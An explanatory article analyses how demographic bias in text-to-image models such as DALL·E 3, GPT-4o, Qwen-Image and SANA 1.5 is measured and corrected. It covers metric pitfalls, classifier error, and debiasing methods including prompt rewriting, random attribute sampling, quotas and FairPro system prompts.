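In March 2025, OpenAI published figures for DALL·E 3 and for the image generation built into GPT-4o. It used underspecified prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It separately tested prompts for which variety would be historically wrong.

| Measure | DALL·E 3, single people | 4o, single people | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
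|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Prompts with mixed gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Prompts with mixed race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |

The newer system produced more variety on every entropy and mixed-output measure, with larger gains for race than for gender. But the East Asian share fell from 7% to 2% in pictures of one person and from 13% to 4% in pictures of groups, so entropy can rise even when one racial group appears less often. OpenAI named no target distribution and said its data did not imply a single correct balance, so the figures show whether the pictures became more varied but not whether they came closer to a mix that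 OpenAI wanted.

The gender figures for single people look inconsistent at first. A 79/21 split has an entropy of

−(0.79 log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 log₂ 0.21) = 0.74

but OpenAI reported 0.27. The likely explanation, which is an inference from how OpenAI describes its method, is that the company calculated entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged. An average of 0.27 would mean that most single prompts still produce nearly one gender.

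The mixed-output figure supports this. If every prompt had produced 79% men, about 99% of prompts would have given both genders at least once in 20 tries. OpenAI reported 46%, so the other 54% gave the same gender all 20 times. Those prompts have an entropy of zero, so the rest must average about 0.59, roughly the entropy of an 86/14 split, for the overall average to reach 0.27. A user who repeatedly asks 4o for one kind of person will therefore often get only men or only women, even though the pooled split is 79/21.

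The per-prompt results in Balestri (2026), *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, show the same effect. Balestri generated 400 images with each of four near-synonymous prompts in OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The share of men was 99% for "a human being", 92% for "an individual", 64% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone". The pooled images are 71% men and have an entropy of 0.87, but the average entropy of the four prompts is 0.57.

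### A fair generator with a bad score

Small samples create a different problem. Park and colleagues generated ten pictures for each prompt and scored them by their normalised distance from a uniform distribution, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1 (all one group). With two groups, dividing the distance by its largest possible value gives

score = |2 × share of men − 1|

A generator that picks men and women with equal probability will often produce an uneven split in ten pictures, just as ten coin tosses often do.

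| Split among ten pictures | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 0 |
| 6–4 either way | 41.0% | 0.2 |
| 7–3 either way | 23.4% | 0.4 |
| 8–2 either way | 8.8% | 0.6 |
| 9–1 either way | 2.0% | 0.8 |
| 10–0 either way | 0.2% | 1 |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives an average of about 0.25, so a perfectly fair generator would seem to have a quarter of the maximum possible bias. Generating more pictures per prompt lowers this average, to about 0.08 with 100 pictures. Adding more prompts doesn't lower it, because the score can't be negative and so an excess of men on one prompt never cancels an excess of women on another. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes a similar upward error in common measures of how much a model's accuracy differs between groups.

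The number of categories can raise the score further. Park and colleagues used three gender categories. If the uniform reference gives each a third, a generator that produces exactly half men, half women and nobody in the third category scores 0.5. The systems they tested mostly scored between 0.7 and 1, well above what chance or an empty category would produce, so the skew was real. But a score of 0.8 does not mean "80% biased", and even a good rule is unlikely to bring the score to zero. Comparisons between two systems are safer if both use the same prompts, categories and number of pictures. Park and colleagues call a uniform reference a simple choice and say that the right distribution depends on context.

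### How the choice of prompts changes the result

In OpenAI's 2023 trial, an early DALL·E 3 generated mostly white, young and female people, but in the 2025 test, 86% of the people shown alone were male.

Both results can be correct. The trial pictures came from a small group of users who typed whatever they liked, and some presumably asked for women, so the pictures reflect the users' wishes as well as the model's default. The 2025 test used only prompts that left the person's attributes open, and at least some of those named male-dominated jobs. OpenAI also tuned ChatGPT's rewriting after the trial and later removed the diversity rule. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

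The choice of occupations alone can greatly change the measured share of men. In Gupta and Brown's test, 76.4% of the pictures showed men. Half of the pictures were of occupations that the study counted as historically female, and 57.6% of those showed men, which implies that about 95% of the other half did. The same four models would therefore produce almost all men in a test of engineers, pilots and surgeons, but only a moderate majority of men in a test of nurses, teachers and florists.

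Two medical studies of DALL·E 3 got such different results that the first suggests OpenAI overcorrected for bias and the second that it hardly corrected at all. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Choi, Chung and Sun, 2026) requested 300 pictures of a physician specialising in adult critical care in July and August 2024. Women made up 78% of the physicians and non-white people 90%, compared with 27% and 46% of the real workforce. In September, Gandhi and colleagues requested 250 profile photos of ophthalmologists, of which 79% showed men and 93% showed white people.

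The difference in specialties is too small to explain this. Gandhi and colleagues' prompts ended with "in North America", which the rewriting step may have treated as specifying the person's ethnicity. That wouldn't obviously explain the reversal in gender, and neither study tested this explanation. The safest conclusion is that a claim about "DALL·E 3's bias" means little without the exact prompt.

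The results also depend on which company made the model. With Balestri's four prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 94% women, while GPT Image 1.5 produced 71% men. Both produced about 96% white people. Pooling the two models gives a fairly moderate 61.5% women, which describes neither of them. GPT Image 1.5 also produced a higher share of white people on these prompts than 4o did in OpenAI's own test (67%). The models, prompts and classifiers all differ, so this doesn't prove that diversity declined, but it is a good reason not to apply the 2025 figures to later products.

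### Who labels the faces?

All these measures need someone, or some program, to assign each picture to a category. A program that is right 97% of the time sounds good enough. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, explain why it may not be:

measured share of women = true share × a + (1 − true share) × (1 − b)

Here a is the chance that the classifier labels a woman correctly, and b is the chance that it labels a man correctly. Suppose both are 97%. If half the pictures show women, the two kinds of error cancel and the measured share is 50%. If only 5% show women, the measured share is 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 7.7%. The classifier overstates the share of women by more than half because there are many more men to mislabel. The relative error is largest for the rarest group, which is often the one an audit is trying to count.

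Teo and colleagues tested a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy on thousands of generated faces that people had labelled by hand. Its estimate of one gender's share was off by 4.98% of the true value. Some published improvements from debiasing methods were smaller than that error, including one of 2.35%. Teo and colleagues cut the error to 0.62% by estimating the classifier's error rates and correcting for them. Few audits of image generators make this correction. Gupta and Brown checked their classifier against one author's labels for 50 pictures, and the labels matched on 48. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 87%.

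Race is much harder to label than gender. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, on face photographs with known labels. LLaVA got gender right 96% of the time and race only 56%. It correctly identified the race of 80% of the white faces, but only 24% of the Latino, 22% of the Middle Eastern and 8% of the Southeast Asian faces. With looser cropping, which left some background in view, accuracy rose to 52% for Latino faces and fell to 62% for white faces.

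OpenAI's 2025 figures use the same seven racial categories and show 0% Southeast Asian people for both models, in images of individuals and of groups. The models may have drawn none, or if OpenAI's classifier had a weakness like LLaVA's, it could have put Southeast Asian faces in other categories.

Using a second judge helps to find such problems. Park and colleagues labeled all their pictures with Llama 3.2 and then again with InternVL3. Qwen-Image's average scores for gender and ethnicity were almost identical under both judges. Its age score was 0.98 with Llama's labels and about 0.82 with InternVL3's, so the apparent size of the age skew depended partly on the judge. Even when two judges agree, both can be wrong, since models with similar training data can make the same mistakes.

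Human reviewers are not always more consistent. Choi and colleagues measured agreement between two reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.44 for one set of pictures to 0.87 for another. Gandhi and colleagues' reviewers agreed more closely, with an average of 0.92, but still disagreed in about 10% of cases on whether an AI-generated doctor looked over 50.

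Some researchers avoid labelling race, as Luccioni and colleagues did with their clusters. Nizam and Davis instead measure skin tone, which is at least visible. But lighting, camera and background can shift the measured tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale, according to Balestri. Balestri's software corrected for lighting, but the women in the pictures often wore blush, which may have made their skin measure darker than the men's. Skin tone also can't stand in for race when the target uses racial categories. A generator could match a population's shares of light, medium and dark skin and still leave out East Asian people.

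### How close is close enough?

In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) found in a review of the field that studies commonly measure the gap between a system's output and a target, such as an even split or workforce statistics, without specifying how large a gap would be acceptable. Without that threshold, an audit can show that one system is more skewed than another, but not whether either one passes.

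One threshold in the literature is to be within five percentage points of the US workforce share. Naik and Nushi found that only 8 of 43 occupations met it. But testing for a gap that small takes a large sample. Gupta and Brown's 100 pictures per occupation and model give a margin of error of up to 9.8 points either way. If the target were 50% women and a generator's true share matched it, a sample of 100 would still miss by more than five points about 27% of the time. Reducing the margin of error to five points takes about 385 pictures per occupation. Even then, if women were truly 5% of the pictures, errors by the 97%-accurate classifier in the earlier example would shift the measured share by 2.7 points, over half of the five allowed.

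## Does asking for diversity or rewriting the prompt work?

The loosest way to pursue a demographic target is to add a general request for fairness to the prompt and leave the rest to the image model. A developer gets more control by having a language model rewrite the prompt to describe specific people, and even more by having a program draw attributes from the target distribution and insert them into the prompt.

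### A general request for fairness

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, added clauses such as "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender" to prompts for Stable Diffusion and two small open models, minDALL·E and DALL·E-mini. The clause states a principle but describes nobody, so it gives the image model no visible attribute to draw. For each wording they counted the men and women in each profession and computed

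score = sum of |men − women| / sum of (men + women)

The score is 0 if every profession has an even split and 1 if each profession shows only one gender.

When software labelled the pictures, the gender clause lowered Stable Diffusion's score from 0.84 to 0.71 and minDALL·E's from 0.68 to 0.43. Bansal and colleagues also tried moral statements unrelated to gender, and these sometimes lowered the score more. "If compassion is the basis of morality" lowered DALL·E-mini's score from 0.90 to 0.71, while the gender clause only lowered it to 0.80. When people labelled a smaller set of Stable Diffusion's pictures, "if honesty is the best policy" lowered the score to 0.53 and the gender clause to 0.68. Small samples may explain part of this, but if an unrelated proverb works as well as the instruction, the improvement may not come from the instruction's meaning.

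The clause also caused other problems. With it, Stable Diffusion overcorrected for police officers, drawing more women than men. Human raters judged 8.5 of every nine Stable Diffusion pictures of professions good with the original prompt, but only three of every nine with the gender clause. Bansal and colleagues did not recommend the method for practical use.

Newer models handle language better, so they might respond more sensibly. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested five of them on chief executives, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. They made ten pictures of each occupation with a neutral prompt and ten with a fairness-aware one, about 500 in all. The fairness-aware prompt added a request for a realistic picture of one person, free of stereotypes, with varied genders and ethnicities "across the batch". These are the averages over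 the five occupations:

| Model | Women, neutral | Women, fairness-aware | White, neutral | White, fairness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% | 72% | 4% | 16% |
| Imagen 4.0 (Google) | 58% | 84% | 66% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 76% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Grok-2 Image (xAI) | 40% | 82% | 68% | 8% |

The white shares leave out pictures that the annotators labelled as neither Asian, Black nor white.

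The gender balance of FLUX's images barely changed, though they showed far fewer white people. Imagen, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and Grok-2 overcorrected on race. In Imagen's images of chief executives, everyone was white before the change and no one was white after it. DALL·E 3 showed almost no white people even with neutral prompts, perhaps because OpenAI had already rewritten those prompts.

The averages also obscure that the fairness-aware prompt often replaced one default gender with another instead of producing a mix. With neutral prompts, 15 of the 25 combinations of model and occupation produced only one gender, which was female in seven cases. With the fairness-aware prompt, 13 still did, and all 13 were entirely female. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's athletes, for example, changed from all men to all women. Each combination had only ten pictures, but a generator with even odds would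 produce a single gender in all ten only about once in 500 runs.

The wording probably contributed, because it asks for diversity "across the batch" while the code that Raza and colleagues published requests one picture at a time. The model has no record of the other pictures, so it can only make each one look "diverse" separately. If the most likely result is a woman who isn't white, it will keep producing that result.

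### A language model as the rewriter

A rewriting step can replace "diverse" with a description of a particular person. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, tried ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral as rewriters for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. Peinl instructed each language model to analyse which biases a picture generated from the user's prompt might show, and then to write adjusted prompts. The language model could write a separate prompt for each of the four pictures the user would receive.

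Peinl defines bias as a model's tendency, when given a neutral prompt, to deviate from population statistics in an unfair or harmful way, so an uneven split isn't necessarily biased. In Germany, women are more than half of doctors but less than 3% of professional firefighters. A set of four pictures can't match the firefighter figure, since one woman would be 25% of the set.

The rewriting clearly helped with ordinary job prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The last column counts the prompts whose four pictures left out the under-represented gender entirely:

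| Rewriter | Men | Non-white people | Prompts with one gender missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 25% | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 53% | 57% | 1 |
| Claude | 56% | 54% | 0 |
| Llama | 54% | 48% | 7 |
| Mistral | 51% | 56% | 2 |

Llama's overall share of men was slightly closer to half than Claude's, but one gender was still missing from the results for seven of its prompts. Peinl found that ChatGPT and Claude were better at turning the analysis into visible traits, while Llama often analysed the problem well and then wrote a poor prompt. Some rewriters simply replaced "a photo of X" with "a photo of a diverse group of X", which produced a group instead of one person.

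A language model that rewrites prompts also works without seeing the image model's pictures, so its changes may miss the actual bias. For example, the image models mostly drew women for "an emotional person", but the rewritten prompts varied the person's age, ethnicity and emotion and did little to vary gender.

Rewriting detailed prompts caused more problems. Peinl tested five from Civitai, a website where people share generated images and their prompts. A soldier's gun disappeared, Mistral turned the soldier into four female soldiers, and ChatGPT emphasized birds so heavily in another prompt that Stable Diffusion XL drew two people with bird heads. The language models made changes that users had not requested, and the image generator then appeared to have ignored the prompt. Prompts about historical figures mostly went better, although Mistral made three of four kings of England female.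 Peinl suggests telling the language model to leave elaborate prompts unchanged, a condition missing from the instructions.

Rewriting also takes time. On the university's hardware, Llama took about 20 seconds to write the prompts, and the image generator took 14 seconds to make four pictures. A much smaller language model, Phi-4, took 0.4 seconds, but its prompts repeatedly included "diverse representation", even for pictures of one person. Park and colleagues, whose work on system prompts comes up in the next section, also got weak results from rewriting the user's prompt.

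### Why "with equal probability" is a weak instruction

Peinl's rewriters could vary four prompts within one reply, but ChatGPT, under its December 2023 rule, had no record of what other users had received. Without that record, the instruction works only if the language model can make each choice a fair random draw, just as a fair coin lands on heads about half the time regardless of earlier tosses.

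Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked six language models to write image prompts describing a person in a coat, in 1,000 separate requests per model, and gave exact demographic targets based on the US Census. The target for men was 49.5%, but men were 75% of the people GPT-4o described, 60% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and between 3% and 32% for the other four models. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, against a target of 20%, and 33.5% of the people it described were Asian, against a target of 6.5%.

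The instructions called for coats in seven colours in equal shares, but Llama 3.3 made 96% of them green. This makes it harder to blame social stereotypes alone, because these models had trouble following specified proportions of any kind.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the surrounding software picks a word at random according to those probabilities. To follow an instruction to choose a man or a woman with equal probability, the model must therefore give the two continuations equal probability. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 and examined the probabilities they assigned. Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%. Its base version, which had not gone through the later training that turns a model into an assistant, gave each digit between 8% and 14%. The later training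 may therefore make the probabilities much less even.

Newer and larger models also failed to choose options in the requested proportions. When Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose one of four computer servers to inspect, each with equal probability, it picked the server it chose least often in about 0.1% of 1,024 requests, instead of 25%. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, did not produce the right proportions either.

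Details that should not matter can also change which answer a model prefers. In Gu and colleagues' tests, reordering a list of options changed which ones the models favoured, so the order in which a rule lists ethnic groups could affect who appears. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that the bias of simulated coin tosses varied with how the odds were phrased. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Tails" almost every time in English, Spanish and Chinese, but leaned towards "Heads" in French. A developer who checks a rule only in English could therefore miss a different skew in other languages.

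Gu and colleagues found two workarounds that help. When they showed a model all its previous draws, it came reasonably close to equal proportions. When they supplied a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters correctly used it to choose from ten options.

However, the model can't reliably supply that number itself. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) collected "random" strings from several models and found that all of them overused some characters. Letting the model write and run code works better, but not always. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, the environment that ran the code apparently restarted its random number generator from the same point each time, so the program kept returning the same answer. The simplest remedy is for the developer's own software to draw the number before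 the language model or image model receives the request.

### Drawing the attributes in a program

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, describe this remedy mathematically. Let z stand for a value of an attribute, such as "female" or "male". The probability of a picture is then

p(image | text) = Σ p(z | text) × p(image | text, z)

where Σ means adding up the result for every value of z. For "a nurse", with only two genders in play, the formula takes the probability that the nurse is a woman and multiplies it by the probability of this particular picture given a female nurse. It then adds the same product for a man. The skew that a default produces lies in p(z | text), which the image model has absorbed from its training data. FairT2I replaces that term with a distribution the developer has chosen and leaves the other term to the image model.

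A language model lists the attributes the prompt leaves open and the possible values of each. A program then draws a value and adds it to the end of the prompt, for example "a portrait photo of a nurse, gender: male".

Suppose the program produces the ten random numbers below, one for each of ten requests for "a nurse". With equal odds, any number under 0.5 gives a woman (W) and any other number gives a man (M). If the target is instead the share of women among US registered nurses, 87%, the cut-off rises to 0.87.

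| Target | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.35 | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | W | M | W | W | M | W | M | W | M | W | 6 |
| 87% women | W | W | W | W | W | W | M | W | W | W | 9 |
| List contains only "female" | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | 10 |

The equal-odds row has six women rather than five because the draws are random, but over thousands of requests the share would settle very close to half. A developer can also choose a target between the two. Sakurai and Sato's method can weight each group by its real share raised to the power 1/T:

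chance of z = share(z)^(1/T) / Σ share^(1/T)

With T = 1, 87% of the draws are women. With T = 2, the share is 72%, and it approaches 50% as T grows.

The last row shows how the method can fail even with a perfect random number generator, because the program can't draw a value that is missing from the language model's list. DeepSeek-V3, one of the two language models Sakurai and Sato used to list attributes, listed only "female" as the gender for 14 of 131 occupations and only "male" for 21. With its lists, 94% of the nurses fell into five groups, all female. GPT-4o listed at least two genders for every occupation, and with its lists many of the nurses were men. For attributes as basic as gender, a developer could avoid the problem by putting a fixed list in the code.

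The method worked well when the lists were complete. Before the intervention, about 86% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of chief executives most resembled reference pictures of white men. With GPT-4o's lists, no combination of ethnicity and gender exceeded about 14%. Human raters' scores for pictures of occupations rose from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 5 for variety but fell from 4.1 to 3.8 for matching the prompt. Part of that drop came from adding attributes where they didn't belong. For the prompt "inspiration", GPT-4o listed genders, races and ages, and the pictures no longer reflected the word.

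### Keeping count

Random draws reach the target only on average. A newspaper editor who wants 50 pictures with exactly 25 women needs a quota instead. Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DebiasPI*, built a loop that sets one:

1. The user states how many pictures each group should have.
2. The image generator picks a group, makes a picture and reports its choice, or a separate classifier labels the picture.
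3. The program subtracts one from that group's remaining number.
4. When a group reaches zero, the program tells the generator not to pick it again.

Bonna and colleagues tested the loop on DALL·E 3 with news headlines about career success that mentioned no gender or race. Their experiments show what each added degree of control achieved:

| Instruction to DALL·E 3 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Headline only | 98.5% | 1.5% |
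| Choose from "male, female" | 71% | 29% |
| Choose 50% male, 50% female | 56% | 44% |
| The same, with counting | 50% | 50% |

The comparison is imperfect because the later prompts also asked for a single person facing forward. The result in the third row is better than the evidence on random sampling might suggest. With 200 pictures, a fair process would miss an even split by at least this much about 10% of the time. But DALL·E 3 made the pictures in groups of five, so it had some record of its earlier choices. Requesting each picture separately would probably have given a worse result.

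Counting also worked for harder targets. In a test with nine racial groups and 50 pictures, each group appeared five or six times. A request for 90% women produced 45 women and five men.

Quotas can balance the full set of pictures without balancing the order in which groups appear. DALL·E 3 starts with the groups it tends to produce, and the program intervenes only when one of them has used up its quota. In the nine-group test, Black characters appeared often at first but not at all after the 35th picture. An editor choosing from the first ten pictures would not have had a balanced set. Bonna and colleagues suggest dividing the run into smaller groups, each with its own quotas. Drawing every choice at random, as FairT2I does, avoids this problem.

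The count is also accurate only if the labels are. If the program relies on DALL·E 3's report that it has drawn a woman, the reports will be balanced but the pictures may not be. A balanced count also doesn't measure how the pictures portray people. When Bonna and colleagues gave DALL·E 3 a list of groups, 93 of 200 pictures had two panels, showing a person before and after success. In 14 of these, the skin tone differed between the panels, and the successful person was lighter in all 14.

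### Can a language model supply the target?

All these programs need a source for their target proportions. In Nizam and Davis's tool, the user can ask GPT-4o for real-world proportions. For "a doctor", GPT-4o returns each group's share, its sources and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is too low, the program uses equal shares instead.

In their example for doctors, GPT-4o returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The program multiplies each share by the number of pictures and rounds the results so that they add up to that number. For 50 pictures, that gives 27 White, 10 Asian, 3 Black and 10 other doctors. The program writes a separate prompt for each group, so it needs no random draw.

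The allocation worked well in tests with equal shares. Nizam and Davis sorted the pictures into light, medium and dark skin and measured the squared distance from an even three-way split. Across 30 occupations, the average distance fell from 0.129 to 0.030 in their main image model, and by 69–91% across the four models they tried. When they tested Bansal and colleagues' method on the main model, the average was 0.378, much worse than no intervention, because most of the people it produced had dark skin. Nizam and Davis think captions seldom mention light skin, so image models respond much more strongly to words for dark skin than to words for light skin. Allocating a fixed number of pictures to each group limits the effect of that imbalance.

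But those results provide little evidence about whether GPT-4o's proportions are right, because the main tests gave equal weight to every group it listed. When the target does use real proportions, they are for race, while the evaluation measures skin tone, so the pictures could shift in the expected direction even if GPT-4o's percentages were wrong. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the targets may be inaccurate or biased, and that errors would carry through to the pictures.

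The confidence score is weak protection because it comes from the same language model as the percentages. A score of 0.82 would be informative if, for example, about 82% of answers with that score were correct, which a developer would have to check against official figures. The sources are more useful because a person can look them up, but someone has to open them, since language models sometimes cite documents that don't exist or don't contain the figure.

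The proportions are most credible where good statistics exist, as for doctors in the United States. The figure of 5.8% for Black doctors is close to the 6% that Conitzer and Leben give. The worldwide figures that Nizam and Davis used by default are much less credible. Countries record race differently or not at all, so a global percentage of "White" doctors would be largely guesswork, even with a high confidence score.

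A developer also doesn't need to request the figures each time. A few hundred occupations cover many of the requests where this problem arises, and a person could check the statistics for each one and store them in a table. The language model would then only have to match "a physician at work" to the row for doctors, and ordinary code could draw at random from the figures in that row.

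## Can the system prompt itself add or remove bias?

When the text encoder is a language model, a developer can change the system prompt that precedes the user's words instead of rewriting the words themselves. These encoders come with a default system prompt, which their developers wrote to get more detailed pictures. Park and colleagues suspected that this default also narrowed the range of people shown. They looked for evidence of this, then built FairPro, which has the language model write a new system prompt for each request.

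### How an instruction about colour and texture affects a botanist

Qwen-Image's default system prompt instructs the language model to describe the colours, shapes, textures, quantities and spatial relationships in the image. SANA 1.5's longer system prompt instructs it to write an "enhanced prompt" and includes examples, one of which turns a sleeping cat into a small, fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill. Neither instructs the model to specify a gender, an age or an ethnicity. The closest instance is another SANA example, which describes a busy street with "a diverse crowd of people".

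When a user asks Qwen-Image for "a botanist", the instruction takes effect in three steps:

1. The software puts the system prompt in front of the user's words.
2. The language model processes the whole text in order. The numbers it computes for each word depend on the words before it, so "botanist" gets different numbers after an instruction to describe details than it would without one.
3. The software passes the numbers for the user's words to the image model and drops those for the system prompt.

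The language model never writes a description during this process. Park and colleagues hypothesize that the instruction still pushes the encoding towards what a description would contain, and that a detailed description of a botanist usually depicts a particular kind of botanist.

### Do language-model encoders produce more skew?

To test this, Park and colleagues wrote 1,024 prompts, 256 at each of four levels of detail. The set is named SysBiasBench on the project page. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered six image models, and a revision covered eight. Each model generated 10,240 images, ten per prompt. Llama 3.2 labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and body type of the main person in each image, and the score was the normalised distance from an even split. The score excluded any attribute stated in the prompt.

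| Level of detail | Example | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | "a CEO" | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| One stated attribute | "an Asian CEO" | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| Attribute and activity | "an Asian CEO is listening to music" | 0.908 | 0.888 |
| Occupation expanded by a language model | A paragraph about the person and setting | 0.940 | 0.848 |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, expanded the prompts without any instruction about fairness, and it sometimes added stereotypes. It made an agricultural scientist a middle-aged man with a trimmed beard and a home health aide a woman in her late 40s. Park and colleagues conclude that such rewriting increases bias. The Qwen-Image results fit that conclusion, but SANA 1.5 had its lowest bias score on the expanded prompts.

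Two of the original six models, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, use a language model as text encoder. With InternVL3 as the judge, they averaged 0.87 and 0.86, while the two Stable Diffusion and two FLUX models averaged between 0.81 and 0.84. The ranking doesn't hold for every attribute. With Llama's labels, FLUX.1-dev had the highest ethnicity score, and Qwen-Image had one of the lower ones.

This comparison is only correlational. The six models also differ in training images, size and image networks, any of which could explain a gap of a few hundredths.

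The gap was also small in a later test. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored pictures of 1,831 scenes from 0 to 5 for how strongly they showed a known stereotype. Qwen-Image averaged 3.39, and Stable Diffusion 3, which has no language-model encoder of this kind, averaged 3.22. The researchers chose the scenes because Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in them, so even this gap may be overstated.

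### Evidence from inside the encoder

Park and colleagues ran three tests on the language models themselves. One test used Gemma 2, the language model in SANA 1.5. They gave it the usual system prompt and user prompt, but had it write a description. For "a farmer", all ten descriptions used male words, and all ten pictures showed men. Descriptions of "a fashion designer" featured women.

They then classed each prompt's ten descriptions as male or female if more than half showed that gender, and did the same for its ten pictures. The two labels matched for 64% of the occupation prompts, 55% of the prompts with one stated attribute, and 53% of those that added an activity.

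Park and colleagues consider this agreement meaningfully high, but some of it would arise by chance. If 70% of the occupations counted as male in the descriptions and 70% in the pictures, and the rest as female, the two would agree 58% of the time even if they were unrelated. SANA 1.5 also wrote the descriptions only for the test and doesn't write them when it makes a picture. Qwen-Image's language model tended to reply that it could see only a blank image, so this evidence comes from SANA 1.5 alone.

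The other two tests changed only the system prompt, so they can isolate its effect on the language model. In one, the model chose between a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman for each of 256 occupations. Removing the system prompt made 27% of the male-leaning occupations and 36% of the female-leaning ones neutral. However, 24% of the neutral occupations acquired a lean, mostly towards women.

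The remaining test compared the encoding of each occupation with the encodings of gendered words such as "man" and "she":

gender lean = similarity to male words − similarity to female words

Similarity is measured by the cosine, which equals 1 when two encodings point in the same direction. The leans became much weaker without the system prompt. Even with it, they were small, at about 0.025 or less, and the test doesn't show how large a lean must be to affect the image.

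Removing the default system prompt hardly changed the pictures, which suggests that the prompt isn't the main source of the skew. Qwen-Image's average score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 and SANA 1.5's from 0.876 to 0.867. For gender, the attribute in both controlled tests, SANA 1.5's score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. With InternVL3's labels, Qwen-Image without a system prompt still averaged about 0.86, higher than any of the four models without a language-model encoder.

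The paper's first version called system prompts "a primary driver of biased behavior", while the abstract for a 2026 workshop calls them "an important pathway". The images support the weaker claim better, and even that may overstate the effect of the default prompts. A system prompt clearly changes the encoding, but most of the skew remains without one.

### How FairPro writes a new system prompt

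FairPro uses the language model that is already part of the image generator. For "a dental assistant", it works like this:

1. The software inserts the user's prompt into a fixed request. The request asks what would go wrong if the generator used its original system prompt here, and mentions stereotypes, lack of diversity and cultural assumptions.
2. The language model writes a short analysis. In the published example, it identifies the assumption that dental assistants are women.
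3. It then writes a new system prompt, which asks for a description of a dental professional with details of clothes, tools and setting, and tells the encoder to avoid gender stereotypes.
4. The software replaces the default system prompt with the new one and encodes the user's words, which stay as they were.
5. The image model makes the picture from that encoding.

FairPro is supposed to keep what the user stated and vary the rest. In the example pictures for "a female data engineer", everyone is a woman, but their ethnicities differ. The published request contains no explicit rule to preserve stated attributes. Instead, FairPro relies on leaving the user's prompt unchanged, so the word "female" still reaches the encoder. The skew scores leave out stated attributes, so they don't measure how often the images contradicted them.

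These are the averages over all four levels of detail:

| Attribute | Qwen-Image, default | Qwen-Image, FairPro | SANA 1.5, default | SANA 1.5, FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.925 | 0.816 | 0.906 | 0.771 |
| Age | 0.978 | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.933 |
| Ethnicity | 0.826 | 0.741 | 0.828 | 0.709 |
| Body type | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.823 | 0.745 |
| Average | 0.902 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.790 |

The average fell by about 6% for Qwen-Image and 10% for SANA 1.5. If every prompt had the same gender skew and the judge never used its third category, "unknown", Qwen-Image's split would go from 95/5 to 87/13 and SANA 1.5's from 94/6 to 84/16, so each prompt would still produce mostly one gender.

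The raw scores slightly understate the improvement. With three categories and only ten pictures, a generator that chose men and women with equal probability would score about 0.56 rather than zero. FairPro removed roughly 30% of Qwen-Image's gender skew above that level and 40% of SANA 1.5's.

The effect on age was small, partly because the prompts are about people at work, who are mostly adults. With InternVL3's labels, the improvement in age was larger, about 0.04 for both models, but SANA 1.5 showed no improvement in body type. The gains in gender and ethnicity were nearly the same with both judges, so they are the most reliable results.

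If FairPro writes one system prompt for each request, that may explain why the gains stop where they do. Every picture for the request would then come from the same encoding, and only the noise would differ. The new wording can weaken the encoding's lean towards women, which gives the noise more influence over the result. But it can't assign "male" to half the pictures, as a program can by drawing attributes at random.

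FairPro also adds computation, because the language model must write an analysis and a new system prompt, one word at a time, before it encodes the user's prompt. Park and colleagues call the overhead minimal because it takes only one extra run of the language model. That is probably fair for Qwen-Image, which took Dai and colleagues about 48 seconds per picture on a data-centre processor. Users would notice the delay more in a generator that makes a picture in a second or two.

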